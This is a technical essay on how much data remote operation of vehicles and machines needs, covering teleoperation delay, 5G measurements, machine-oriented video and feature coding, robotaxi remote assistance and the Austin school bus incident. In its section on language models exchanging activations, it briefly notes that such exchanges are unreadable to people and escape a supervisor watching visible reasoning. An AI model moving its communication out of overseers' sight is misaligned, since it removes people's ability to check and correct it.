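Delay causes trouble even when the picture is perfect. In the early 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell, in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much longer a simple task took when operators had to wait to see the effect of their commands. In a follow-up with simple and complex tasks, Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the same strategy without instruction. They made a movement, stopped, waited to see the result and then made the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy made completion times predictable from measurements without any delay. In simplified form,

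T ≈ T₀ + N(d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, d is the round-trip delay and r is the operator's reaction time. A ten-second task with five waits takes about 26 seconds if the delay is 3 seconds and the reaction time is 0.2.

A remotely driven vehicle keeps moving while signals travel between it and its driver. In *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966) had thirty people steer a vehicle along a course at 2 to 5 miles per hour with a delay of 2.6 seconds, about the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. At the highest speed, the vehicle covered almost 6 metres before a command took effect. The study tested a predictor, which calculates where the vehicle will be once the commands already sent have arrived. Sheridan's (1993) review of thirty years of such research, *Space teleoperation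 through time delay*, discusses predictive displays and supervisory control, in which the machine makes the fast corrections. A predictor works well for the vehicle's own motion, which follows from the commands, but it has no comparable basis for predicting a pedestrian's.

On roads, much shorter delays matter. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people could generally steer when the video was less than 100 milliseconds old, got rapidly worse beyond that, and found driving nearly impossible above 500 milliseconds. The Oak Ridge driver coped with about twice that delay, probably because an empty dirt track leaves more room for late corrections than a traffic lane. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a small vehicle changed lanes at walking pace on a banked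 road with a delay of 500 milliseconds. Without steering assistance, its inner wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the line in three trials.

It is unclear whether delay or a poor picture hinders operators more. *VISTA* (2026) compares emulated networks for surgical robots, with 75 trials on each. Rural 4G and a low-orbit satellite link gave almost the same average picture quality, but the success rate was 35% on rural 4G and 71% on the satellite link. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), clinicians' ratings of a connection's acceptability correlated more strongly with video quality (0.78) than with a lack of noticeable delay (0.61). These findings are compatible, since average picture quality can hide freezes, and a clinician's rating of a connection is not a measure of success at the task.

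A low data rate can also cause delay. In the endovascular study, a link of 25 million bits per second could not carry a video stream of 30 million bits per second, though it could have carried a slightly coarser one. The picture froze so badly that the researchers left this setting out of their user trial.

### Requirements for remote driving

3GPP, the main standards body for mobile networks, sets requirements for remote driving. The current version, published as ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026), specifies 25 million bits per second from the vehicle and 1 million to it, with a latency of at most 5 milliseconds and 99.999% reliability.

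*Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), a group of carmakers and telecommunications companies. The 5GAA assumes four cameras sending 8 million bits per second each, or 32 million in total, and wants 99% of this data to arrive within 100 milliseconds. Commands to the vehicle take only 400,000 bits per second, but 99.999% of them should arrive within 20 milliseconds. The vehicle therefore sends 80 times as much data as it receives, but the limits on commands are stricter because a late command directly affects the vehicle's motion.

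The 5 milliseconds in the 3GPP specification cannot cover the whole path from the scene to the operator's eye, since a camera that takes 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames. The network alone would probably take longer than that specification allows. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues modelled a typical centralised 5G network and calculated average delays of about 11 to 15 milliseconds from the vehicle to the control centre, depending on how the network divides its time between uploads and downloads. Most networks reserve about four-fifths of that time for downloads because phone users mainly download, but a remotely driven car needs most of it for uploads.

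The data-rate requirements are more flexible than they look. One European trial ran four cameras on a total of 4.5 million bits per second, a seventh of the 5GAA figure. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues found that a network needs only half as much radio spectrum per vehicle at 14 million bits per second or less as it does at 32 million. Plans for 6G call for higher rates. Next G Alliance's *Autonomous Vehicles (fully cooperative and automated vehicle) Teleoperated driving* lists 101 to 500 million bits per second even for the link to the vehicle, which is at least 250 times what the 5GAA allows for commands and apparently more than steering and braking could use.

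### Measurements over 5G

Fezeu and colleagues tested existing networks by driving loops around Minneapolis and streaming recorded sensor data to a nearby server. The three American network operators they measured carried an average of 47 to 78 million bits per second from the vehicle. That is more than enough for a camera, which needed 8 million, but far too little for lidar, which measures distances with laser light and needed 277 million. Even after heavy thinning of the lidar data, half of the scans took two seconds or more to arrive.

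With a lightly compressed picture from the front camera, 29% of frames missed the 100-millisecond limit. Stronger compression cut this to 0.5%. Using three cameras raised it again, to 13% with one streaming method and 4% with another. Late frames come in clusters. If they were evenly spread, a 0.5% miss rate would mean about one late frame every seven seconds, which would be harmless. The delay rose by 86% on average while the phone switched from one mast to another. In one stretch with three cameras, it climbed to four seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel 56 metres, and stayed high for more than half a minute.

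Commands had a median delay of 17 milliseconds, but only 64% of them arrived within 20, far from the 99.999% that the 5GAA wants.

Other measurements suggest that the radio link is often the smaller part of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports that video from a test car in Luxembourg took 202 milliseconds to get from the camera to the operator's screen, with an error of about 50, while a command and its acknowledgement took only 47. The car's steering sometimes lagged by up to 750 milliseconds, and the team judged the system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour. For *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), researchers put a flashing light in front of a camera and a light sensor on the screen. Most readings fell between 150 and 160 milliseconds, and the 5G network would add 18 to 20. A faster network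 would hardly change the total, since most of the delay comes from capturing, compressing and displaying the video.

Some of the difficulty of remote driving lies with the driver. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 cases in Las Vegas where a safety driver had to step in because of the remote driver's performance. Remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience, and this improvement doesn't require more data.

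### Putting a computer in the operator's chair

The 3GPP specification for remote driving sets the same data rate, 25 million bits per second, whether a person or software operates the vehicle from a distance. This suggests that the high rate comes from the task rather than from the operator being human, since either operator has to find things like a cyclist in the camera's data.

Delay also impairs driving by computer. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 30 simulated runs at each of six latency settings, in which an automatic lane-keeping program replaced the human driver. The program's errors grew out of proportion to the delay, and some runs ended in collisions. A program that predicted the vehicle's motion might do better, as a person with a predictor does.

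Operators receive far more data than they use mainly because the selection happens at the receiving end, after the data has been sent. This can also happen when one machine sends data to another. The 3GPP specification provides for 1,000 million bits per second for vehicles that share sensor data when a collision is imminent, 40 times its requirement for a remote driver's video.

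## How little data machines need to send each other, and when they need more

A computer can often work with far less video data than a person needs, because engineers can test which parts of the picture its recognition program uses and discard the rest. The Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), the committee behind most digital video formats, is finishing two standards based on this idea. In both, the sender does part of the selecting that the receiver would otherwise do. Vehicles that exchange lists of detected objects do nearly all of the selecting before they send anything.

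### Video that only a program will watch

Video Coding for Machines (VCM) still sends pictures, but reduces the data in them first. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The sender tracks each object from frame to frame, and where the objects barely move, it keeps only the first frame. It lowers the resolution as far as the size of the objects allows. A detection program then marks the regions that matter, and the sender simplifies or removes the background. If the task is to find birds, for example, the sender can remove the trees. Finally, it reduces the number of brightness and colour levels and compresses the result with an ordinary video compressor. The receiver rebuilds full-sized video, synthesises the missing frames and runs the recognition program on the result.

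The teleoperation system of Shires and colleagues also filled gaps with synthesised frames, and could hide a person for up to three seconds. A VCM sender that tracks objects is safer because it examines every frame before dropping any. The standard's simplest setting lacks this protection because it discards a fixed share of frames, up to seven in every eight. If the detection program misses an object, the sender may remove that object along with the background, and a better program at the receiving end cannot restore it.

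In 2022, MPEG received 17 responses to its call for Video Coding for Machines (VCM) technology. The best of them cut the bitrate by 57% for tracking objects, 45% for outlining them and 39% for detecting them, with no loss of accuracy.

However, people may find video processed with VCM hard to use. The processing affects how the video looks to a viewer without degrading the machine's performance (MPEG, 2025), so a supervisor checking what the machine found would see a picture prepared for a program. SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*, which discusses drones that inspect wind turbines, lists as an open research question whether engineers could verify suspected defects from selected clips. One remedy is to send the video in two layers, a compact one for the machine and a second that restores the picture when a person wants to see it.

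### Sending a half-finished computation

Feature Coding for Machines (FCM) sends a neural network's intermediate values instead of a picture. In a network that recognises objects, the early layers turn pixels into *features*, numbers that describe patterns at each position in the image, and the later layers turn features into names and locations. With FCM, the camera runs the early layers and sends the features to a distant server, which runs the rest.

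Without compression, this would be worse than sending video. Eimon, Merlos and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Coding for Scalable Machine Vision*, describe a common type of detection network that produces four grids of features, with 256 values at each position. The grids are usually 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the picture's width and height, so the number of values per pixel is

256 × (1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 + 1/1,024) = 21.25

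At 32 bits per value, the uncompressed features take up 680 bits per pixel, 28 times the 24 bits per pixel of the uncompressed colour picture.

FCM removes most of this. A small neural network merges the four grids into one compact set, and the sender drops the channels that hardly vary (each channel is a layer of the grid for one kind of pattern). The sender rounds the remaining values to 10 bits, tiles them into a grey image and compresses the image like a video frame. It also sends the average and spread of the original values, which the receiver uses to correct distortions before running the rest of the network.

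Eimon, Merlos and colleagues compared FCM with sending ordinary compressed video to a server that runs the whole network. Their figures compare the two methods at equal accuracy, averaged over a range of quality settings. The last column is the time needed to compress the features divided by the time the camera would have needed to finish the recognition itself.

| Task | Dataset | Bits saved | Compression time relative to finishing on the camera |
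|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining objects | OpenImages photographs | 94% | 6.2 |
| Detecting objects | OpenImages photographs | 95% | 14.3 |
| Detecting objects | SFU video, classes A and B (highest resolution) | 38% | 3.0 |
| Detecting objects | SFU video, class C | 86% | 3.4 |
| Detecting objects | SFU video, class D | 86% | 2.6 |
| Tracking objects | TVD video | 95% | 0.8 |
| Tracking people | HiEve video, 1080 lines | 95% | 0.4 |
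| Tracking people | HiEve video, 720 lines | 93% | 0.4 |

The average saving is 85%, but the last column weakens part of the case for FCM. The network is split because the camera lacks the computing power to run all of it. But for detection on photographs, compressing the features would take the camera 14 times as long as running the rest of the network, after which it could send just a short list of results. Only in the tracking tests does FCM reduce the camera's total work. These times come from test software on a general-purpose processor, so dedicated chips may do better.

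For detection on SFU class C, a network running entirely on the camera scores 63.7 out of 100. Eimon, Adzic and colleagues found that FCM scored about 62 at 1 to 1.85 million bits per second, while ordinary video needed 7.8 to 22 million for similar accuracy. In tracking on TVD, FCM matched the full network at 406,000 bits per second, while ordinary video needed almost 10 million, about 25 times as much. At 406,000, FCM scored half a point above the full network, which the researchers tentatively attribute to mild compression noise, but a difference that small on a handful of clips may well be chance. At 148,000 bits per second, FCM scored only about one point below the full network.

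Neither new standard is better for every task. *CompressAI-Vision* (2025), which describes the software that MPEG uses for such tests, reports that FCM needed 41% to 73% fewer bits than VCM for detection on SFU, depending on the compressor's settings. For tracking on TVD, it needed 19% to 27% more. Under one setting, FCM needed anywhere from 23% fewer bits to 135% more on individual tracking clips, so an average from one dataset is a poor guide to how either standard would perform on a new camera.

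Better picture compression helps with compressing features less than one might expect. In tests by Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, replacing the newest video compressor inside FCM with its predecessor, which many devices already have in hardware, raised the bitrate by only 1.4% on average. Going back one more generation raised it by 32%. Much of the progress in video formats has gone into making pictures look good to people, which does little for a neural network.

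VCM has taken longer than planned. MPEG intended to finish it by April 2026, but VCM only became a Draft International Standard in January of that year, when MPEG (2026) moved the target to late 2026. According to SIGMM Records, VCM reached Final Draft International Standard, the last stage before publication, at the October meeting in Hangzhou. FCM is one stage behind. MPEG issued its first formal draft in spring 2026, and FCM became a Draft International Standard in Hangzhou.

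Companies can also keep their present video formats. ISO (2026), the international standards body, has published a technical report on tuning ordinary encoders and receiving systems for machine analysis. A group within the committee that develops conventional video formats has worked on the same problem, but Perera, Adzic and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparative Analysis of VCM and AhG8 for Machine Vision Applications* that VCM outperformed the group's methods in most tests.

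### Lists of objects

A vehicle that completes the recognition on board can send its conclusions. For each object, the message might give a type, a position, a speed, a heading, a size and some measure of how certain each of these is. Twelve such numbers at 16 bits each come to 192 bits, so 200 bits per object is a reasonable first guess. For a busy junction with 50 objects and ten updates a second, the data rate is

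50 objects × 200 bits × 10 per second = 100,000 bits per second

A modest video stream of 5 million bits per second takes 50 times as much.

Vehicle communication standards give figures close to this guess. In Europe, vehicles broadcast their position and speed in a Cooperative Awareness Message one to ten times a second. 3GPP plans for 50 to 300 bytes per periodic message of this kind, before security data. Ten 300-byte messages a second come to 24,000 bits per second.

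A second European format, the Collective Perception Message, lets a vehicle report other objects its sensors detect, including pedestrians who carry no transmitter. In *Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception in Connected and Automated Driving*, Thandavarayan, Sepulcre and Gozalvez (2019) modelled an early version with about 121 bytes of fixed content and 35 bytes (280 bits) per object. A message describing 50 objects is 1,871 bytes long, and sending ten a second takes about 150,000 bits per second, plus signatures and descriptions of the sensors. The 3GPP specification for remote driving assumes a similar rate for vehicles with less automation that share sensor information: 1,600 bytes ten times a second, or 128,000 bits per second.

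Actual data traffic can be lighter, because the rules for these messages let vehicles leave out objects that have changed little since the last report. A vehicle reports an object again only when the object has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than half a metre per second, or gone unreported for a second. A car at a steady 50 kilometres per hour covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so it appears in roughly every third message, while a parked car appears once a second. If all 50 objects were cars moving at that speed, the total would fall to about 56,000 bits per second.

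By the standards' figures, an object list takes about 1% to 3% of the data rate of the video stream. The comparison is fair only if the receiver accepts the sender's conclusions. Suppose two vehicles each detect part of a cyclist behind a hedge, but neither with enough confidence to report one. Both object lists are empty, so a computer that combines them finds nothing. If the vehicles had exchanged images or features, the same computer might have identified the cyclist from the two partial views.

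### When machines need more than people

The 3GPP specification also covers this case. It gives a rate of 1,000 million bits per second for sharing sensor data before an imminent collision, nearly 8,000 times the rate for the short messages, although both are exchanges between machines.

The highest-bandwidth links are usually inside the vehicle. Uncompressed video from a single camera exceeds even that rate, and automated vehicles carry several cameras as well as lidar. The cable is short and cheap, so engineers have little reason to send less data.

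Moving part of the computation elsewhere can also increase the amount of data. The features of an ordinary detection network are already much larger than the picture, and *Towards Large Model Feature Coding* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem grows with the size of the model. In one of the paper's tests, the vision model DINOv3 represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels as 1,029 lists of 4,096 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, this comes to 67 million bits, while the picture itself takes 6.3 million bits before compression.

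The amount of data therefore starts high at the camera, rises further in the early layers of the network and drops to almost nothing when the network outputs a label. An engineer who has to divide the work between two computers can greatly reduce the data sent between them by choosing where to split the network. Splitting it in the middle makes sense mainly when the camera can't run the whole network, or when the owner doesn't want recognisable pictures to leave the device.

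### Language models that skip the words

Language models show the same pattern in a more extreme form. A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations, which its layers revise one after another. After the last layer, the model outputs a single next token. When two models communicate in text, they exchange only these tokens, not the activations.

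A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. FalconMamba, one of the language models that Pang and colleagues tested, has 4,096 activations per token at the point where they split it. At 16 bits each, these activations take up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. This is a difference in capacity, and it doesn't by itself mean that models could communicate thousands of times more information by exchanging activations.

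However, a token's activations may contain less information than the 65,536 bits used to store them. Many of the values depend on one another, and rounding them more coarsely may not change the answer. A model also computes its activations from the tokens it has read, so by the data processing inequality, they cannot contain more information about the text than the tokens do. Ten tokens carry at most 166 bits, so their activations, which take up 655,360 bits, also hold at most 166 bits about which tokens they were. A second copy of the same model, given the same text, could compute the activations itself, so it would learn nothing by receiving them.

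Activations can still be useful to a different model, or to one that has not seen the text. They reflect what the sender learned in training, and they can preserve alternatives that are lost when it outputs a single word. They also save the receiver some computation. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, paused one model partway through its layers, combined its activations with those of another model and let it continue. In coordination games and reasoning tests, this method did up to 27% better than a conversation in ordinary language and used less than a quarter of the computation. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to translate one model's key-value cache into a form that another model could use. This cache stores intermediate values for the text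 a model has already processed. The receiving model was about 3% to 5% more accurate than when the first model sent it text, and answered about twice as fast.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of models reason and pass on their work through internal values, without extra training. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, and the groups finished about four times as fast.

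These gains are real but far smaller than a factor of 4,000. The increase in speed comes largely from not having to write out text one token at a time, which has little to do with how much information gets across. The increase in accuracy is better evidence that the receiver used information that the text left out, but the best cases overstate the method's benefit, and none of the three experiments measured the difference in bits. One way to measure it would be to compress the activations further and further until accuracy fell, as the developers of FCM do with image features.

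Pang and colleagues have built a benchmark for this kind of compression, covering vision, language, audio and image generation. It tests models split between computers rather than separate models exchanging data, but the problem of sending activations is much the same. They found that existing feature compressors are poorly suited to large models. In the language model Qwen3, for example, values are spread widely in one half of the cache and packed closely together in the other. Image generation is especially sensitive to compression, since a slight distortion in the values that represent the prompt can change what the picture shows.

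Until compression improves, sending activations over a network will take a lot of data. In the setting that Pang and colleagues used for Qwen3, the cache from the first five layers has 5,120 values per token, or 81,920 bits at 16 bits each. A 500-token message would therefore take 41 million bits, nearly as much as an uncompressed high-definition image. Sending it over the 5-million-bit link from the video example would take eight seconds, compared with less than two milliseconds for the text itself. People cannot read activations, so a supervisor who relies on a model's visible reasoning would not see what the models exchanged this way. For now, the method suits models that run in the same data centre, where the links are so fast that the size of the message hardly matters.

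## How autonomy changes what crosses the link

In direct teleoperation, video and steering commands flow constantly over the link. Engineers can reduce this traffic by moving some decisions into the vehicle. If the vehicle can follow a path by itself, its operator needs to see the road only when choosing the next path, so the link can carry an occasional picture instead of video.

### Marking a path in one picture

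Carnegie Mellon University built a system of this kind, called STRIPE, in the 1990s. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Supervised TeleRobotics using Incremental Polyhedral-Earth geometry* puts the data rate of ordinary remote driving at about 5 megabytes, or 40 million bits, per second for sharp black-and-white video. STRIPE replaces the video with a repeated exchange:

1. The vehicle sends one image from its camera.
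2. The operator clicks on a series of points in the image, called waypoints, to mark the route.
3. The workstation sends the vehicle the positions of these points in the image.
4. The vehicle works out where each point lies on the ground and steers towards it.
5. The next image travels to the operator while the vehicle drives.

The fourth step is the hard one, because a point in an image gives a direction but not a distance. Suppose the camera is 2 metres above the ground and the line of sight to a waypoint drops 1 metre for every 10 metres it travels. On flat ground, the line meets the road 20 metres ahead. If the road climbs 1 metre over the first 10 metres, the line meets it after only 10 metres, and a vehicle that assumed flat ground would turn 10 metres too late.

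STRIPE corrects this error as the vehicle drives. Several times a second, the vehicle measures its position and tilt, treats the ground beneath it as part of a flat plane, and projects the original image points onto that plane again. The estimate may be poor for a distant waypoint, but it is good by the time the vehicle has to steer for that waypoint, because the ground under its wheels is then nearly level with the ground there. The vehicle therefore needs neither a terrain map nor a second camera to judge distance.

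At 30 frames per second, each image in the 40-million-bit-per-second video stream takes about 1.3 million bits. Sending one image a minute uses about 22,000 bits per second, roughly 1/1,800 of the rate for video. The commands, a handful of points, take far less data.

*STRIPE* (Kay, 1995) describes successful demonstrations with a converted army vehicle on several types of terrain. Kay designed the method to cope with gaps of tens of minutes between images. The operators had more trouble than the vehicle. Kay informally observed that novices could mark an obvious road but struggled at junctions and off road. The moving scenery in continuous video helps a driver sense which way the camera is pointing, and single images lack this cue. A wider lens shows more of the surroundings, but each pixel covers a larger patch of ground, so the waypoints become less precise. A misplaced waypoint is also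 more serious than a clumsy turn of a steering wheel, because the operator may not see the result until the next image arrives.

Other systems of the period gave the vehicle more to do. *Telerobotic Requirements for Sensing, Navigation, and Communications* (Gage, 1994), written for the US Navy, describes a system from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which the operator marked a path on a video frame and the vehicle avoided obstacles along it. In a Navy system, a remote driver's commands were suggestions that the vehicle modified using its own sensors. Robotaxi companies now describe the input of their remote staff in much the same way.

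### Driving on Mars

Signal delay rules out steering a Mars rover from Earth, however much data the link can carry. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes each way. At its top speed of about 150 metres per hour, NASA's Perseverance rover could travel more than 60 metres before a command based on its latest picture arrived. Planners on Earth therefore send a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover finds its own way around rocks between them. By December 2025, Perseverance had driven about 40 kilometres, and JPL reported that the rover had driven more than 90% of that distance autonomously.

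That month, JPL also let AI choose the waypoints. Anthropic's Claude models planned two routes from the orbital images and slope data that human planners use. After engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. This saved the planners work but did not reduce the data sent between the planets, because the AI ran on Earth and the rover still received a list of waypoints. To reduce that data, the planning would have to run on the rover.

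### What robotaxi assistants do

Robotaxis have a much faster connection than a Mars rover, but most of their operators also avoid steering them remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises the answers.

Six of the seven told Markey that their staff advise the vehicle and do not drive it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. If an assistant fails to answer a request, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

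Motional's letter gives the clearest account of an exchange between a vehicle and an assistant. When the vehicle encounters something unusual, such as a blocked pick-up area, it stops safely and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The vehicle then checks its surroundings again and moves only if its software determines that the manoeuvre is safe.

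At Waymo, the largest of these companies, requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The assistants wait in a pool and answer requests as they arrive, usually within seconds, rather than watching particular vehicles.

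Tesla's assistants have more control. They can change a vehicle's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, or restart its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it. Tesla's letter says that an assistant can take over only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 miles per hour and with fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, its staff had used the tool only in training.

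| Company | Reported one-way latency (milliseconds) | Can remote staff drive? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Median 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | No |

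Tesla's speed limit makes sense given these delays. If Tesla's latency were like Motional's, a car at 10 miles per hour would travel 1.7 metres between the camera capturing a hazard and a command reaching the car, even if the operator reacted instantly. At 2 miles per hour, it would travel about 0.3 metres.

Delay on the link matters less for advice, because the exchange takes several seconds, mostly while a person looks at the scene and chooses an answer. Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher from the Philippines than from the United States, but the extra 100 milliseconds each way add only a fifth of a second. Markey's office criticises Waymo for this difference and argues that every millisecond can count, though its report acknowledges that no research has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous. The report's complaint about missing worst cases is stronger, because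 Waymo, Aurora and Tesla did not provide a worst-case figure, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest messages take.

A pedestrian can step into the road during those few seconds, so advice may be out of date when it arrives, wherever the assistant is. Safety therefore depends on the vehicle checking the advice. Waymo's letter cites a video in which one of its cars waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

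### How much human help the vehicles need

None of the seven companies would say how often their vehicles receive help, but Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit on the share of driving its assistants could attend to. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, which takes 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour. If each assistant dealt with one vehicle at a time and never paused, they could attend to at most about 6% of the driving.

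This supports Waymo's claim that people do not continuously monitor its cars. Assistants still need a detailed view while they are helping. May Mobility's letter mentions raw data streamed to them, and Zoox's staff can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up. But even if each session used as much video as remote driving, autonomy would cut the total data sent to people by at least 94%, because the video would be sent only during sessions.

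The 6% limit is consistent with very different levels of dependence on assistants. If an average request occupied an assistant for ten seconds, the limit would allow about one request per mile, but the true number could be a tiny fraction of that. Waymo reasonably argues that the raw number is a poor measure of its software, which settles the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. But Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the driving plan, a figure that would exclude the requests the software settled alone. Waymo withheld this figure too, as a trade secret.

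May Mobility argued that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. Without the totals, this doesn't show whether its vehicles need less help overall. But Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects the companies withhold the figures to hide how limited their systems are, according to comments reported in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

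The companies were also reluctant to discuss failures. Markey asked about every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none, Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

In remote assistance, the vehicle's software decides when a person should look, and its question influences what the person looks for. A remote driver would handle both. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, it never sends a request, so an assistant has no chance to correct it. A request can also go wrong, as one did in Austin, Texas.

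*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

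All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office thinks the Austin case gives reason to doubt this, and asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The assistant was not overseas, so the case is a poor argument against overseas staff. An outdated picture seems unlikely, since the car had already stopped for the bus and the stop arms stayed out. But the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

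The case points to a general weakness in the companies' assurance. If the assistant suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the vehicle can reject it because its own sensors detect the cyclist. It cannot check an answer this way when it asked for help because its software could not resolve the question. In this case the question was whether the signals were active, and the only evidence against the wrong answer was the evidence that had already proved inconclusive. The check on advice is therefore likely to work best for physical obstacles and worst for questions about what something means, such as whether the law requires the car to wait.

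The question's yes-or-no form may have made things worse, because a one-bit "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not make them out. A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road instead of keeping it waiting for a minute. A company could require a second person to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus, which would take a few more seconds.

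In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, caused no collisions in the incidents under investigation, and do better than human drivers.

The problem also goes beyond remote assistance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes a software fault that let Waymo cars stop for a school bus and then drive off before its signals had ended. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the Austin incident. In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*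 (2026), most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the update, while Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The review has not reached a finding, and it is unclear what part assistants played in the other incidents.

### New rules for remote staff

Politicians have concentrated on where remote staff work and what licences they hold. Senator Edward J. Markey asked the regulator to investigate the industry, and his office announced a bill that would set standards for location, latency, qualifications and reporting. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* describes a May 2026 bill that would require remote staff who perform the driving task for driverless trucks to hold commercial licences and work in the United States. A Washington, DC, bill revised in November 2026 would let a city department limit remote operators' hours and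 set how many vehicles each may handle (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. An earlier version would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to work in the United States and hold California licences, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese’s SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards*. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* and Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) mention only remote drivers when describing the signed law. If the law doesn't cover assistants, Waymo could keep using its staff in the Philippines, because the company classes their work as advice. The legal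 definition of driving may then matter more than how strongly a person's answer influences the car.

Rules on where assistants are located would not have prevented the Austin incident, because the assistant was already in the United States. Reporting requirements would address the problem more directly if they covered how often vehicles request help, what questions they send and how often the answers are wrong.

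### When autonomy does not save data

The general argument for autonomy on narrow links is that onboard processing can replace communication. Gage describes a trade between giving a remote operator enough bandwidth to navigate and giving the vehicle enough computing power to navigate itself. STRIPE, the Mars rovers and the robotaxis support this argument for driving, but they don't show that it holds for everything else a machine is sent out to do.

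Gage gives the example of a reconnaissance robot that finds its own way to a hilltop. It no longer needs to send video for steering, but it still has to send pictures of what it finds, because the pictures are the purpose of the trip. Gage therefore expected the demand for bandwidth to continue unless AI learned to interpret such scenes reliably. AI has since become much better at this, and a robot can often send a short label instead of a picture.

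A person who has to confirm what a machine found needs more than a label. Suppose an underwater robot searches for mines by itself and reports a possible one. The report might take 200 bits, which an acoustic link of the kind Gage describes, at 20,000 bits per second, could carry in a hundredth of a second. To confirm the report, a person needs a picture. An uncompressed high-definition colour image would take about 41 minutes to send, or 50 seconds if compressed by a factor of 50. Better navigation software would not shorten this wait, so the options are a faster link, a smaller picture or trusting the robot's report.

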